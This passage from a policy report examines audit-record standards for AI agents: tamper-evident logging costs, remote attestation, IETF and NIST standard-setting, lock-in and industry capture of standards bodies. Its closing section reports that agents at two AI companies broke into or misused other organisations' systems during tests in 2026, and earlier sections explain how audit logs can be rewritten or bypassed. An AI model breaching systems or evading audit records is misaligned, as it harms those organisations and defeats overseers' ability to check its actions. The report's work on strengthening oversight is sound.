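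The complete system added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30. The researchers measured the blockchain operations on a test network, so the price in real use would vary with fees.

The prototype detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. This confirms that the code works, but the result is not very surprising, since any change to an entry changes its fingerprint. The researchers state that completeness was not a goal, so the 100% detection rate does not cover actions that never reached the recorder.

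Batching also leaves recent events open to tampering. If the office agent performed 20 recorded actions a day, a batch of 100 would take five days to fill. An intruder who took over the machine on the fourth day could rewrite the unfinished batch without contradicting anything on the blockchain. Publishing a fingerprint for every event would shorten this period of exposure, but at the same price per fingerprint, 100,000 events would cost about $230.

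The search test may matter more to investigators. Queries for policy checks and delegations in the recorder's structured fields returned only correct results. In a text search of unstructured logs, about one result in 77 was correct for policy checks and one in 13 for delegations. These figures come from prepared scenarios, but they suggest that agreed fields can save an investigator a lot of reading even when nobody has tampered with the log.

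Sharif gives an overhead of about 2 milliseconds per signed entry and 50 to 200 milliseconds for an outside timestamp. Nian and colleagues measured 8.3 milliseconds, but that included a policy check, so these numbers are a poor basis for ranking the designs. Any of these delays would be hard to notice in an action as slow as sending an email.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. If two companies already agree on an auditor, a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A public blockchain is most useful when companies get into a dispute without having chosen a neutral record-keeper beforehand. It holds only fingerprints of the events, so someone still has to keep the events themselves and agree to disclose them.

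### What remote attestation adds

A company could use the agent's signing key in any program, but remote attestation can tie an entry to known recording software. Kühlewind and Birkholz use attestation to establish that a record is authentic and a transparency log to establish that it existed when its writer claims, and the same record can have both.

Attestation could also help show that a record is complete. Zhao's first condition requires evidence that rules out unrecorded violations, and an independent log is only one way to provide it. If all outgoing mail had to pass through a recorder that attestation showed to be unmodified, the agent's team would find it much harder to leave an email out of the record.

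A company could enforce this through AIMS, which lets it check the state of an agent's software each time it issues or renews the agent's short-lived credentials. It could refuse credentials to any agent whose recorder was missing or altered. The draft allows hardware-backed evidence for this check but does not require any particular kind of evidence.

Attestation cannot show that the employee saw the right address or that the model chose the right file. It also covers only the machine that produced the evidence. If a second program on another machine holds the same mail password, it can send the contract while the attested recorder correctly logs nothing. To prevent that, the mail gateway would have to reject messages from any program that could not show it was using an approved recorder.

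## NIST, the IETF and the contest over an audit standard, 2026

The formats for tamper-evident records are still drafts, so two companies can each pick a different one, and an auditor cannot count on finding either. In 2026 NIST started a programme on agent standards but left most of the writing to industry. Engineers from Ericsson, Fraunhofer and Microsoft asked the IETF for a working group on agent auditing. The IETF turned down their request to meet in July, then let them meet in November. It is unconfirmed whether it has since agreed to form the group.

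### NIST's agent initiative

NIST works on AI agents mainly through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure agents, including how to limit and monitor what they can access once deployed. The request reportedly drew 932 comments.

In February NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, promising to support industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols for agents, and research agent security and identity. The research is NIST's own technical work, while the other two promises are to help others write standards. None of the three commits NIST to a format for audit records.

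A concept paper on agent identity, which NIST's cybersecurity centre published the same month, came closer. It proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents in their own systems. Its questions included how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to link an agent's action to the person who authorised it. In the contract example, the mail gateway's log lacks that link when the agent uses an employee's credentials.

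Any guide that came out of such a project would be voluntary. NIST has more influence through its catalogue of security controls, because FedRAMP requires cloud suppliers to meet many of them in order to sell to the US government. If NIST added the chain of delegation to the catalogue's list of what a record must establish, and FedRAMP adopted the change, those suppliers would have to log that chain.

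### From Shenzhen to Vienna

The IETF tests new topics in "birds of a feather" sessions, or BoFs, which anyone can attend. Some BoFs are meant to show whether a working group should form, while others are only for sharing information. The steering group, made up of area directors, then decides whether to approve a working group's charter.

The IETF's *BOF Requests* lists two early proposals on agents as declined, one on agent discovery from September 2025 and one on collaboration between agents from January 2026. The IETF first held a coordination meeting, CATALIST, in Shenzhen on 18 March. According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, its purpose was to survey the work under way, including at the W3C and the Linux Foundation, and to identify what the IETF could take on. The meeting was not meant to form a group.

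About 40 people in person and 60 online also attended an informal meeting on agent security that week, according to *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*. They discussed gaps in current security standards and how agents from different companies should authenticate each other.

By June the IETF had approved three agent BoFs for its next meeting, in Vienna. Agentproto was about communication between agents, and DAWN was about how agents find each other. The third was a revision of the collaboration proposal declined in January, without the aim of forming a group.

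### The agentproto show of hands

Employees of Cisco, Huawei, Alibaba, Nokia and China Mobile presented agentproto. They wanted a working group to write a session protocol, which would link an agent's exchanges with several parties, and a framework explaining how that protocol fits with other groups' standards. In their example, a user with a business trip booked says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", and the cancellation has to reach the right company through whatever chain of agents made the bookings.

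A shared session could help an investigator as well as a traveller, because every company in the chain would have a common reference for the task. MCP was about to drop its own session identifier in the version dated five days after this meeting.

The session drew 368 attendees by the IETF's count. At the end the chairs put eight questions to a show of hands, with these results in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026):

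| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
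| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The answers on scope and on forming a group look contradictory, because the scope was part of the charter. If all 202 people who answered the scope question were among the 210 who answered the question on forming a group, at least 68 of them rejected the scope and still wanted a group with that charter. They may have expected to fix the text later. At the end of the session, Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, cautioned against confusing the question of whether the scope was correct with whether it was complete.

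The last row deserved more attention because an unimplemented protocol produces no records. Only 42 people said they would implement this one, while 137 said they would write or review documents about it.

None of these counts binds the IETF, which settles consensus on mailing lists. Participants in the room had no power to charter the group, although Forkast, a trade news site, reported that they had "voted 154-51 to charter" it. The chairs left with a charter to revise, and the area director promised a new mailing list. It is unconfirmed whether the steering group has since approved a charter.

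The minutes are a draft. One of the chairs used an AI agent, Claude Code, to compile them from the human note-takers' text, the chat and the slides, and asked participants to correct them, so details of who said what may change.

### What the critics in Vienna objected to

Several people doubted that anyone needed a new protocol. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the communities behind MCP and A2A, which already handle context at scale, would rebuild their work on an IETF session layer. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A has a context identifier for agents working towards the same goal. But Jonathan Rosenberg took MCP's trouble with sessions as evidence that a separate protocol was needed. MCP's removal of sessions only partly supports his view, because its maintainers gave up a link between calls to make servers easier to scale.

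Others thought the plan was too large. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of building blocks that would make the new part work, perhaps only an identifier that travels with a task and rules for passing it on. Trammell noted in the chat that programs inside one company's systems already attach a trace identifier to their calls, but that this does not work in open environments. OpenTelemetry has the same limit, so the trace of the contract email ends at the manufacturer's gateway.

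Ted Hardie proposed replacing "session" with "context propagation" across companies. Hardie also proposed writing the framework first, so that people working on MCP and A2A would not see the result as a competitor. Stephen Farrell preferred to drop the framework, but worried more that the authorisation data passed between agents would be very complicated and that nobody had shown they could handle it safely. Farrell wanted the group to wait until someone else produced a working example, then decide which gaps to fill.

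In the objection most relevant to audit records, Naveed Ihsanullah argued that an audit is only worth building if it can identify who was responsible for the agent. The charter gave auditability as a reason for the work but left identity to the groups responsible for WIMSE and OAuth, the standard by which permission servers issue access tokens. Those groups define credentials for running software, and those credentials expire. In the contract dispute, the agent's token would have expired within the hour, but the lawyer might not complain for months. An auditor would then need a lasting record of who had run "office-agent-4" in November.

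Altanai Bisht objected that the charter ruled out work on how agents behave. Bisht wanted the protocol to carry audit signals that would help applications spot misuse, but did not expect it to detect deepfakes itself. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco, another of the presenters, replied more generally that rules about what an agent may do belonged in the OAuth group. That would keep agentproto manageable, but it does not answer Bisht's objection, because a record of an agent's permissions does not show what the agent did.

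### DAWN and the problem of finding an agent

Two days earlier, the DAWN session had covered how one agent finds another. If the manufacturer's recruitment agent needed another agent to check references in Portuguese, it could query a directory run by a known partner or search the whole internet.

According to the IETF (2026) minutes, Eric Rescorla considered internet-scale discovery implausible, and Rosenberg called it unsolvable. Rosenberg wanted to limit DAWN to a single organisation, where existing directory standards already provide much of what is needed. Jari Arkko proposed starting with one case, in which an agent asks a party it already knows and trusts. Cullen Jennings thought the charter's phrase "within collaborating organizations" meant different things to different people.

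The proposed charter left trust out of scope. Muhammad Usama Sardar said this made little sense, because an agent that searches the internet may find a malicious one. His objection is weaker if DAWN accepts Arkko's limit, because the two sides would already have established trust. Éric Vyncke, the area director, wanted a narrow scope so that the group would not try to "boil the ocean".

Two speakers asked DAWN to consider accountability. Steven Mih wanted a verifiable record of actions, held in a transparency service, that would also work for agents without a domain name. Ihsanullah asked the group to list the identity and accountability properties it depended on, and who would supply them, before it designed a protocol. Otherwise, a log could contain an identifier that could no longer be traced to an agent by the time someone read it.

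The minutes record no show of hands. Vyncke was unsure whether the IETF would charter anything but felt "way more positive" than before, and said a group could be ready by November if discussion went well. Hayes wrote in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* that the IETF had "declined to charter" DAWN in Vienna. This was premature, as the session made no decision either way. Whether a charter followed is also unconfirmed.

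### The AUDIT charter

Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted their audit architecture on 18 May. The next day, three days before the deadline for requesting a session in Vienna, they circulated a charter for a proposed group called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). Sweeney (2026) reproduced the full charter in a reply.

The group would have connected two kinds of event: what passes between the user and the agent, such as prompts and approvals, and what passes between the agent and other systems, such as tool calls. The charter promised four results:

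- a description of the roles in an audit and how data flow between them
- standards for the contents of audit records, including identity, delegation and changes in authority
- extensions to existing protocols so that requests can carry audit information
- advice on running such a system securely and with respect for privacy

The second and third would be on the standards track. The other two would be informational, though the advice could also become one of the IETF's "best current practice" documents.

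The charter also said the group "will not define auditing policies or compliance frameworks", only the technical parts that others need to support them. For the contract email, the group could define how a record shows that user-17 approved the message, but it would not decide whether outside mail needs approval, which companies have to keep the record, or for how long.

This limit makes sense because legal duties differ between countries and industries, and the IETF cannot inspect or punish companies. A group that tried to write one audit policy for banks, hospitals and online shops would probably never finish. But the limit also lets a company use the standard and record very little. OpenTelemetry already names a field for an email's recipient, but leaves it empty by default.

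How much this matters depends on what the group would treat as within scope. A standard for the contents of records can still require certain fields, and a required field for the exact recipient would have settled the dispute over the address. Zhao's recommendation that a second party keep records of every consequential action would be harder to include, because it tells companies how to organise their oversight. A rule on which actions to record would also be harder to include.

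The EU's AI Act has the opposite gap. It requires some companies to keep logs but does not specify a format. A regulator could close both gaps by requiring the companies it supervises to keep AUDIT records of certain actions.

### Shopping agents that log in as their users

Kieran Sweeney, who is building Cred, a product for delegating credentials to agents, objected that the charter suited companies better than consumers. Sweeney gave the example of a consumer whose agent shops across many retail sites, including eBay and small shops on Shopify. Some of these sites have no permission server to issue tokens and instead recognise a customer by a session cookie, which the browser sends with each request after login. If the agent uses the buyer's cookie, the site treats the agent's requests as the buyer's.

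Sweeney argued that AUDIT would work well where every service uses OAuth, but that it also had to work with cookies and shared keys. Sweeney asked for a receipt tied to an action's content, whether or not the site supported OAuth, and for guidance on delegation chains in which one link relies on a cookie.

Kühlewind (2026) replied that the structure of delegation chains was out of scope, but that the architecture should also suit ways of granting authority other than OAuth. In Kühlewind's view, the charter did not say otherwise and mentioned OAuth because it is an IETF technology.

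This is a fair reading of the charter, which lists OAuth only as an example. But the September revision of Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture bases authority and delegation on OAuth and nine related specifications, and gives no equivalent for a site that receives only a cookie. Sweeney has a commercial interest in the gap, and one email is thin evidence of what consumer developers want. The technical point still holds, because a shop that cannot tell the agent from the buyer cannot write the independent record on which the architecture depends.

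### A refusal in July and a meeting in November

Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft filed the request for a session in Vienna, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). They expected about 100 people to attend. The request listed overlaps with six existing groups. Under the request, only the data model for records would be entirely new, and everything else would adapt or extend work that others had started.

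On 6 July, two weeks before the Vienna meetings, the IETF (2026) changed the request's status to "Declined". The request's public history gives no reason. The overlaps and the proposal's newness may both have counted against it, since the architecture had been public for only ten days when Kühlewind filed the final version of the request. A refusal at this stage does not mean the IETF has rejected the idea. The proposal on collaboration between agents got its session at the second attempt, and discovery returned as DAWN after the IETF had declined an earlier request.

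AUDIT got its BoF at the next IETF meeting, in San Francisco in November. The 90-minute agenda barred presentations of draft solutions. After the chairs' introduction, it allotted Kühlewind ten minutes for the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing. It then allotted five minutes to each of three uses: Rosenberg on ordinary users, Warren Kumari on companies that set up cloud services, and Nick Steele on auditing speech and text. It set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter, and ten minutes for the questions chairs use to gauge support.

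*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) confirms that the session took place. The answers to the chairs' questions and any decision on a charter remain unconfirmed.

Flanagan, an identity specialist, worried about the privacy of people who use agents. Someone might ask an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No airline needs to know all of that, but a record of the user's intent could contain it, and shared identifiers could let companies combine the details.

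In Kühlewind and Birkholz's own flight example, the traveller needs linked records to find out which company's agent bought the wrong ticket. Both examples are convincing, but they place opposite requirements on the same record. A standard could meet both only by controlling who can link the records and when, for instance by letting an auditor link them after a complaint while hiding the links from the airline.

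### Who supplies which part of the record

AUDIT would sit on top of work by many other groups. The request by Kühlewind and the September architecture together divide an agent's audit record roughly as follows:

| Part of the record | Where it would come from |
|---|---|
| Which software acted | WIMSE, the IETF group on identities for software |
| Who gave it authority | OAuth |
| Which entries belong to the same task | W3C Trace Context, extended to carry identity and authority |
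| What the user and the agent said to each other | vCon, an IETF format for conversations, or the newer draft by Birkholz and colleagues |
| Which machine wrote the entry | RATS, the IETF group on remote attestation |
| Proof that the entry existed at a certain time | SCITT |
| The layout that holds these parts together | AUDIT |

This arrangement avoids rewriting standards that already work, but a delay or change in any of these groups could hold up AUDIT. The request also suggested that OpenTelemetry and similar projects might implement the format, though the details are undecided. If they did, many companies could get AUDIT through software they already run. The telemetry would still need the separate, signed storage that ordinary traces lack.

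The efforts duplicate each other most in the identifier that links log entries. W3C has a trace identifier and A2A a context identifier, while agentproto proposed a session and AUDIT an "audit context". In Vienna, Dick Hardt described a "mission" that covers every interaction in pursuit of one goal. These identifiers differ in scope, since a mission could last for weeks and contain many traces. But unless the groups agree on how they relate, a company might have to log all five for one task, and an auditor would have to work out which ones another company had kept. The September architecture sets one boundary by leaving session handling to the agent and only referring to it.

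Several other bodies have smaller roles. W3C works mainly on the web itself, and *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication between it and the IETF than people might expect. They do overlap somewhat on identity. The minutes in W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) describe a presentation to its credentials community group of MCPI, a proposal for agent identity, delegation and accountability. The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on the IETF's OAuth, which could supply the evidence that a particular person had logged in. ITU-T, the standards arm of the UN's telecommunications agency, gives governments a formal role that they lack at the IETF. In Vienna, Arnaud Taddei urged agentproto to use ITU's work and not to redefine identity again.

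None of these groups is clearly responsible for recording who owns an agent over the long term. Agentproto and DAWN both looked to WIMSE for identity, and AUDIT would also take its identifiers from WIMSE. An auditor can use a running program's identifier to tell that two entries came from the same software. But if the company behind it has since closed, sold the service or reused the name, the auditor also needs a record of ownership. Ihsanullah's question about who would define such a record was still open when the Vienna meetings ended.

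## Lock-in and capture: who controls the formats

Companies are storing agent records in whatever format their software produces, and each year of stored records makes it harder to switch to another. Large technology firms employ many of the people who write the formats. This gives them influence, but there is direct evidence in only a few cases that one company controls a format. One is MCP, where two Anthropic employees hold a veto.

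### Why early choices persist

Lock-in occurs when users stay with a product or format because leaving it is difficult or expensive. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) explains it with the typewriter keyboard. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival layouts soon appeared. Then typists learned to touch-type on QWERTY. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily learn a new layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main rival manufacturers began to offer QWERTY too.

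David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose it holds one red and one blue ball, and whoever draws a ball puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is two in three, and after a second red it is three in four. Early draws matter most. If the feedback is strong enough, one colour's share eventually approaches 100%, though nobody can predict at the start which colour.

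The keyboard is a disputed example. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, and Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concluded that the layout suited its users' needs. If they are right, QWERTY's survival is poor evidence that markets choose bad standards, though leaving a good standard can still be expensive.

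In agent telemetry, as in typing, changing the tool is easier than moving its users. A software library can produce new attribute names after one update, but its users have built dashboards around the old ones. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that when users move to a new standard gradually, the first to move bear most of the burden of incompatibility, which can hold back a better standard. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, describes the same problem in railways, which seldom change the width of their tracks unless their neighbours do so too. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that existing software should keep the old names by default, which protects users from that burden but also slows the change.

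Firms have different reasons to want compatibility. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled a buyer's gain from a product as:

r + v(y) − p

Here r is what the product is worth to the buyer on its own, y is the number of users the buyer expects in its network, v(y) is the extra value of that network, and p is the price. Suppose three monitoring products have 70, 20 and 10 customers. Each product's network is limited to its own customers unless the formats are compatible, in which case all three share a network of 100. Compatibility makes the smallest product's network ten times as large but the largest product's only 43% larger, and the owner of the largest product loses the advantage of having a bigger network than the other two. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks therefore tend to oppose compatibility, even when it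 would benefit society, while firms with small ones tend to favour it.

OpenTelemetry seems to contradict this, because the project says it has "the backing of all major observability vendors". One explanation, from *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011), is that firms like to standardise the parts that complement their own technology and keep competing where they have an edge. A monitoring company sells storage, search and analysis. The code that collects traces from every agent framework complements those products, and each vendor would otherwise have to write and maintain it alone, so a large vendor gives up little by sharing it.

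### Thirty translators or eleven

A shared schema for traces saves work the way MCP does for tool connections. Six agent frameworks and five monitoring products need 6 × 5 = 30 translators if every pairing has its own, but only 6 + 5 = 11 if they share a schema. Adding a seventh framework would require five more translators without a shared schema and one with it.

The saving shrinks if the schema splits into dialects. If each framework writes one dialect and every monitoring product has to read them all, the total is 6 + 5k, where k is the number of dialects:

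| Dialects | Translators |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 31 |

In 2026, some software produced OpenTelemetry's older names, some its newer names, and some OpenInference's. These three dialects require 21 translators, fewer than the 30 needed with no standard. Five dialects would require more than 30.

A shared schema helps new monitoring companies most. A newcomer would need six translators with no schema, three with today's dialects, and one if everyone used the same names.

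### What a company cannot take with it

*Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) promotes the project as a way to change analysis tools without rewriting code. The claim is plausible, but a company would have to change more than its code. Farrell and Simcoe call a platform vertically open if outsiders can build things for it without its owner's permission, and horizontally open if those things also work with rival platforms. They observe that platform owners usually mean the vertical kind when they call something open, while users mean the horizontal kind. A monitoring product that accepts traces from any agent is vertically open, even if its dashboards can't be used anywhere else.

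Suppose the manufacturer wants to leave its monitoring product after two years. It can change where its agents send new traces, perhaps in an afternoon. The old traces remain in the first vendor's storage, and using OpenTelemetry's attribute names does not oblige the vendor to export them in bulk. The manufacturer could abandon the office agent's traces, but once the AI Act's duties apply, it will have to keep its recruitment agent's logs for at least six months. It might have to pay two vendors during that time.

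The manufacturer's engineers would also have to rebuild their dashboards if the new product used a different query language. Evaluations, which score the quality of an agent's answers, are harder to move. OpenTelemetry has an event for recording a score, but the score depends on the test questions and the model that graded the answers, and the vendor may own both. If the office agent scored 0.82 on the old vendor's tests and 0.74 on the new vendor's, the manufacturer could not tell whether the agent had become worse.

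Attributes that only one vendor uses tie users to that vendor much less strongly if their definitions are public. OpenTelemetry has a separate page for one model supplier, *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations*, which any monitoring company can read. Farrell and Simcoe note that standards groups often allow "vendor specific options" to resolve a deadlock, so such additions are a normal part of reaching agreement.

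Identity services matter more for audit records than for telemetry. A log entry may refer to "user-17" and a numbered grant that only the company's permission server can look up. If the company changes its identity supplier and loses the old server's records, the entry still passes verification, but nobody can tell who "user-17" was.

Trust lists can tie a company to a supplier even when every format is public. Visa's approval of an agent does not carry over to another network's registry, and a rival C2PA trust list would be little use to a camera maker until viewing software accepted it.

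Well-documented cases of companies moving agent records from one monitoring product to another are hard to find, so the size of these costs is uncertain. Converters may reduce them. Farrell and Simcoe point out that two platforms don't need to agree on a common standard first if each publishes its interface and lets the other build the converter. A monitoring company that wants its rival's customers has a reason to build one, but the rival may resist. When Atari developed a converter so that its users could play Nintendo's games, Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property rights based on an encryption chip in each new game.

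### Five tests for capture

A standard is captured when the firms it is meant to bind or put on equal terms control it. Control requires the power to pass or block a text, so counting a firm's employees at a meeting shows only that the firm is present. Five questions help distinguish control from presence: who pays for the work, who drafts, who votes, who can block a decision, and whose products fit the defaults.

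| Body | Who pays | Who drafts | Who votes | Who can block | Whose products fit the defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Contributors' employers | Contributors, mostly through a specialist group | Contributors elect the governance committee | Maintainers and the technical committee | Monitoring products |
| Agentic AI Foundation (MCP) | Member companies | Authors of proposals and working groups | Eight core maintainers, at least three from Anthropic | Two lead maintainers, both from Anthropic | Services that run on many machines |
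| C2PA | Member companies | Members | Steering committee, which includes makers of AI generators | Steering committee; the conformance programme for access to its trust list | Generators and editing programs |
| IETF | Participants' employers | Individuals, many of them company engineers | Nobody; chairs judge consensus | Steering group | Login products that issue OAuth tokens |
| European AI committee | Participants and their employers, with some EU funding | Experts in working groups | National standards bodies | National bodies by vote; the Commission by refusing to cite a standard | Companies that already follow ISO standards |

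The answers to the fourth question are the clearest evidence of control. One company's staff can veto a change to MCP, and firms that sell AI generators run the coalition that decides whose credentials count as trusted. Both arrangements could allow capture, whether or not anyone has used them that way. Of the five, only the European committee needs a public authority's approval for its work to have its main effect.

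Defaults are weaker evidence of capture. Removing sessions from MCP suited Google, but it also suited any other company with a busy server, so the choice doesn't show whether Google pushed it through or was simply right.

### Seven people and 2,800 companies

CNCF reports that more than 12,000 people from over 2,800 companies have contributed to OpenTelemetry since it began. The project itself counts over 150 contributing companies each month. Far fewer people make the decisions. OpenTelemetry's *Announcing the 2025 Governance Committee Election Results* (2025) reports that 273 of 702 eligible voters voted. In December 2026, the project's member list named seven people with authority over the AI conventions. Two were maintainers, who make or approve design decisions, and five were approvers, who review and approve changes.

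The current maintainer list gives account names but not employers. A copy from about January 2025 shows both of today's maintainers working at Microsoft. They may have changed jobs since, so this is weak evidence of who employs them now. Still, it shows how a very broad project can depend on a narrow group for one part of its work.

OpenTelemetry's rules limit any single firm's power on its technical and governance committees. The *tech committee charter* bars any employer from holding more than a quarter of the technical committee's seats. In the older copy, Microsoft and the monitoring company Lightstep each had two of the ten members. The *governance charter* limits each company to two members of the governance committee and requires candidates to have endorsements from people at three different companies. But the quarter limit doesn't cover the maintainers of an individual set of conventions,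 and monitoring companies could still hold most of the technical committee's seats between them.

Employers pay for much of this work. Grafana Labs employed one member of the governance committee to work full-time on the project, and that member described having to make clear which "hat" they were wearing in a discussion. Making this clear helps, but a firm that can pay for a full-time engineer will have more say than a user who volunteers in their spare time.

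Contribution counts are harder to interpret. Dynatrace, another monitoring company, claims more than 46,000 contributions to OpenTelemetry, but that total covers the whole project, and a corrected typo might count as much as a new attribute. There seems to be no published breakdown by employer for the AI conventions, so it is unclear which companies did most of the drafting.

### Who attended in Vienna

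The IETF publishes attendance lists with affiliations, which makes presence much easier to measure. These are the main groups among the 368 people listed for the agentproto session in July 2026:

| Affiliation | People |
|---|---|
| Huawei, with its US research company Futurewei | 36 |
| Cisco | 18 |
| China Mobile | 16 |
| Ericsson | 9 |
| Nokia | 9 |
| Google, Meta and Microsoft | 9 (3 each) |
| Amazon Web Services and Anthropic | 4 (2 each) |
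| OpenAI | 1 |
| Government bodies | About 12 |

These are minimum figures, because 40 people gave no affiliation. Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer was one of them.

Phone companies and network equipment makers far outnumbered the companies that build the leading AI models. Anthropic had only two attendees, but one was Paul Carleton, who has real power over a competing protocol, MCP, as one of its core maintainers. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, had one person on the attendee list.

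The five companies whose employees presented agentproto had 76 people on the list, but only 38 people in the session said its initial scope was correct. The show of hands was anonymous, so nobody can match the answers to employers. Even if all 38 worked for those five companies, half of the companies' attendees did not support the scope. Sending many people did not win the room's support on that question, though it may have helped on others.

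### The European committee's missing list

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of their joint AI committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct it from LinkedIn profiles and other public pages. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

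The method relied on people advertising their own membership, and the Commission said there were actually more than 200 experts. The main finding is probably still right, because the Commission accepted that industry supplied most of them, calling this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

National standards bodies cast the votes, so the committees that decide each country's position matter more than the list of experts. Two of the 89 members of Britain's AI committee came from civil society, and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee came from industry. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar views in a meeting and "all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a leader has to present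 the position agreed by the national committee.

European trade unions, consumer groups, environmental groups and small businesses each have an accredited organisation that receives EU money to take part in setting standards, but these organisations have no vote. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), experts said that the time required, the complexity of the process and industry's dominance kept civil society from taking part meaningfully.

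Industry still lost an important argument over Europe's standard for quality management. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large US companies wanted Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard on how organisations manage AI. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also the European editor for quality management. The European experts found that it covered organisations and their processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products, and they agreed to review it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The committee also had trouble with ISO's definition of risk, which could have let a firm weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit.

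The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. Farrell and Simcoe describe such delays as a common drawback of consensus, because participants can hold up a text they dislike. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large firms wanted the delay, but offered no direct evidence. Whether or not they intended it, companies that lost the argument over the text gained time, because late standards were one of the EU's stated reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, including the logging duties.

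### Paying to read the rules

Anyone can read the IETF's drafts, OpenTelemetry's conventions, MCP and C2PA's specification for free. The draft European edition of the AI logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, costs at least €105.20, according to DIN (2025). That price is negligible for a company that sells recruitment software, but it might matter to a rejected applicant who wanted to check whether the software's log met the standard, especially since the European edition also relies on documents about risk and quality management.

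While a text is still open to change, secrecy is a bigger obstacle than money. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the committee's documents. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who else attended a meeting. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle of standards bodies and that participants were reminded of the code at the start of each meeting. That reply does not address the objection, since the code itself requires participants to keep the names secret.

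Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission has replied, but the outcome is unconfirmed.

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the public's right to read finished standards. Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. The court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them, because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

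The ruling is of limited help with agent logs. It concerned harmonised standards, and the European logging draft, prEN 18229-1, will become one only if the Commission cites it. By then, outsiders can no longer change the text. The ruling also gave the groups access to the documents they had requested, but did not make every standard free to download. ISO/IEC 24970 may be a harder case, because the European draft makes parts of that international document compulsory by referring to them.

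### What incumbents bring

Defenders of industry's role can point to expertise and adoption. An engineer who runs a large mail service knows which events it can record without slowing down. Farrell and Simcoe add that private firms have little reason to contribute before they can see a market, so early work depends heavily on universities and public laboratories. Fraunhofer's part in the audit drafts fits that pattern, but a research institute cannot put the result into millions of products. Certificate Transparency worked because Google could change Chrome. In Vienna, far more people offered to review agentproto's documents than to implement its protocols.

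Companies' expertise is a good reason to let them draft standards, but a weaker reason to let them outnumber everyone else when national bodies decide how to vote. A regulator or trade union can judge what a log is for without knowing how to build one.

The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes experts' proposal to split standard-setting into a "twin track". They think the current process suits standards that make products work together or set minimum levels of safety. Under the proposal, the Commission could preside over drafting, which would reduce industry's opportunity to exploit the process.

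Engineers can settle how a logging standard formats timestamps, and nobody loses much if their employers prefer one layout. The standard also covers whether a recruitment agent has to log the reference check that moved an applicant down the ranking. That choice is different because it determines what evidence the applicant can obtain.

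## Whether shared formats strengthen oversight: the incidents of 2026 and the arguments

In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into or misused other organisations' computer systems during tests and internal work. Both companies kept detailed records of what their agents did, but took between nine days and about two months to find the relevant records. A shared format would have made the later investigations easier, but they probably would not have started much sooner.

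### The break-in at Hugging Face

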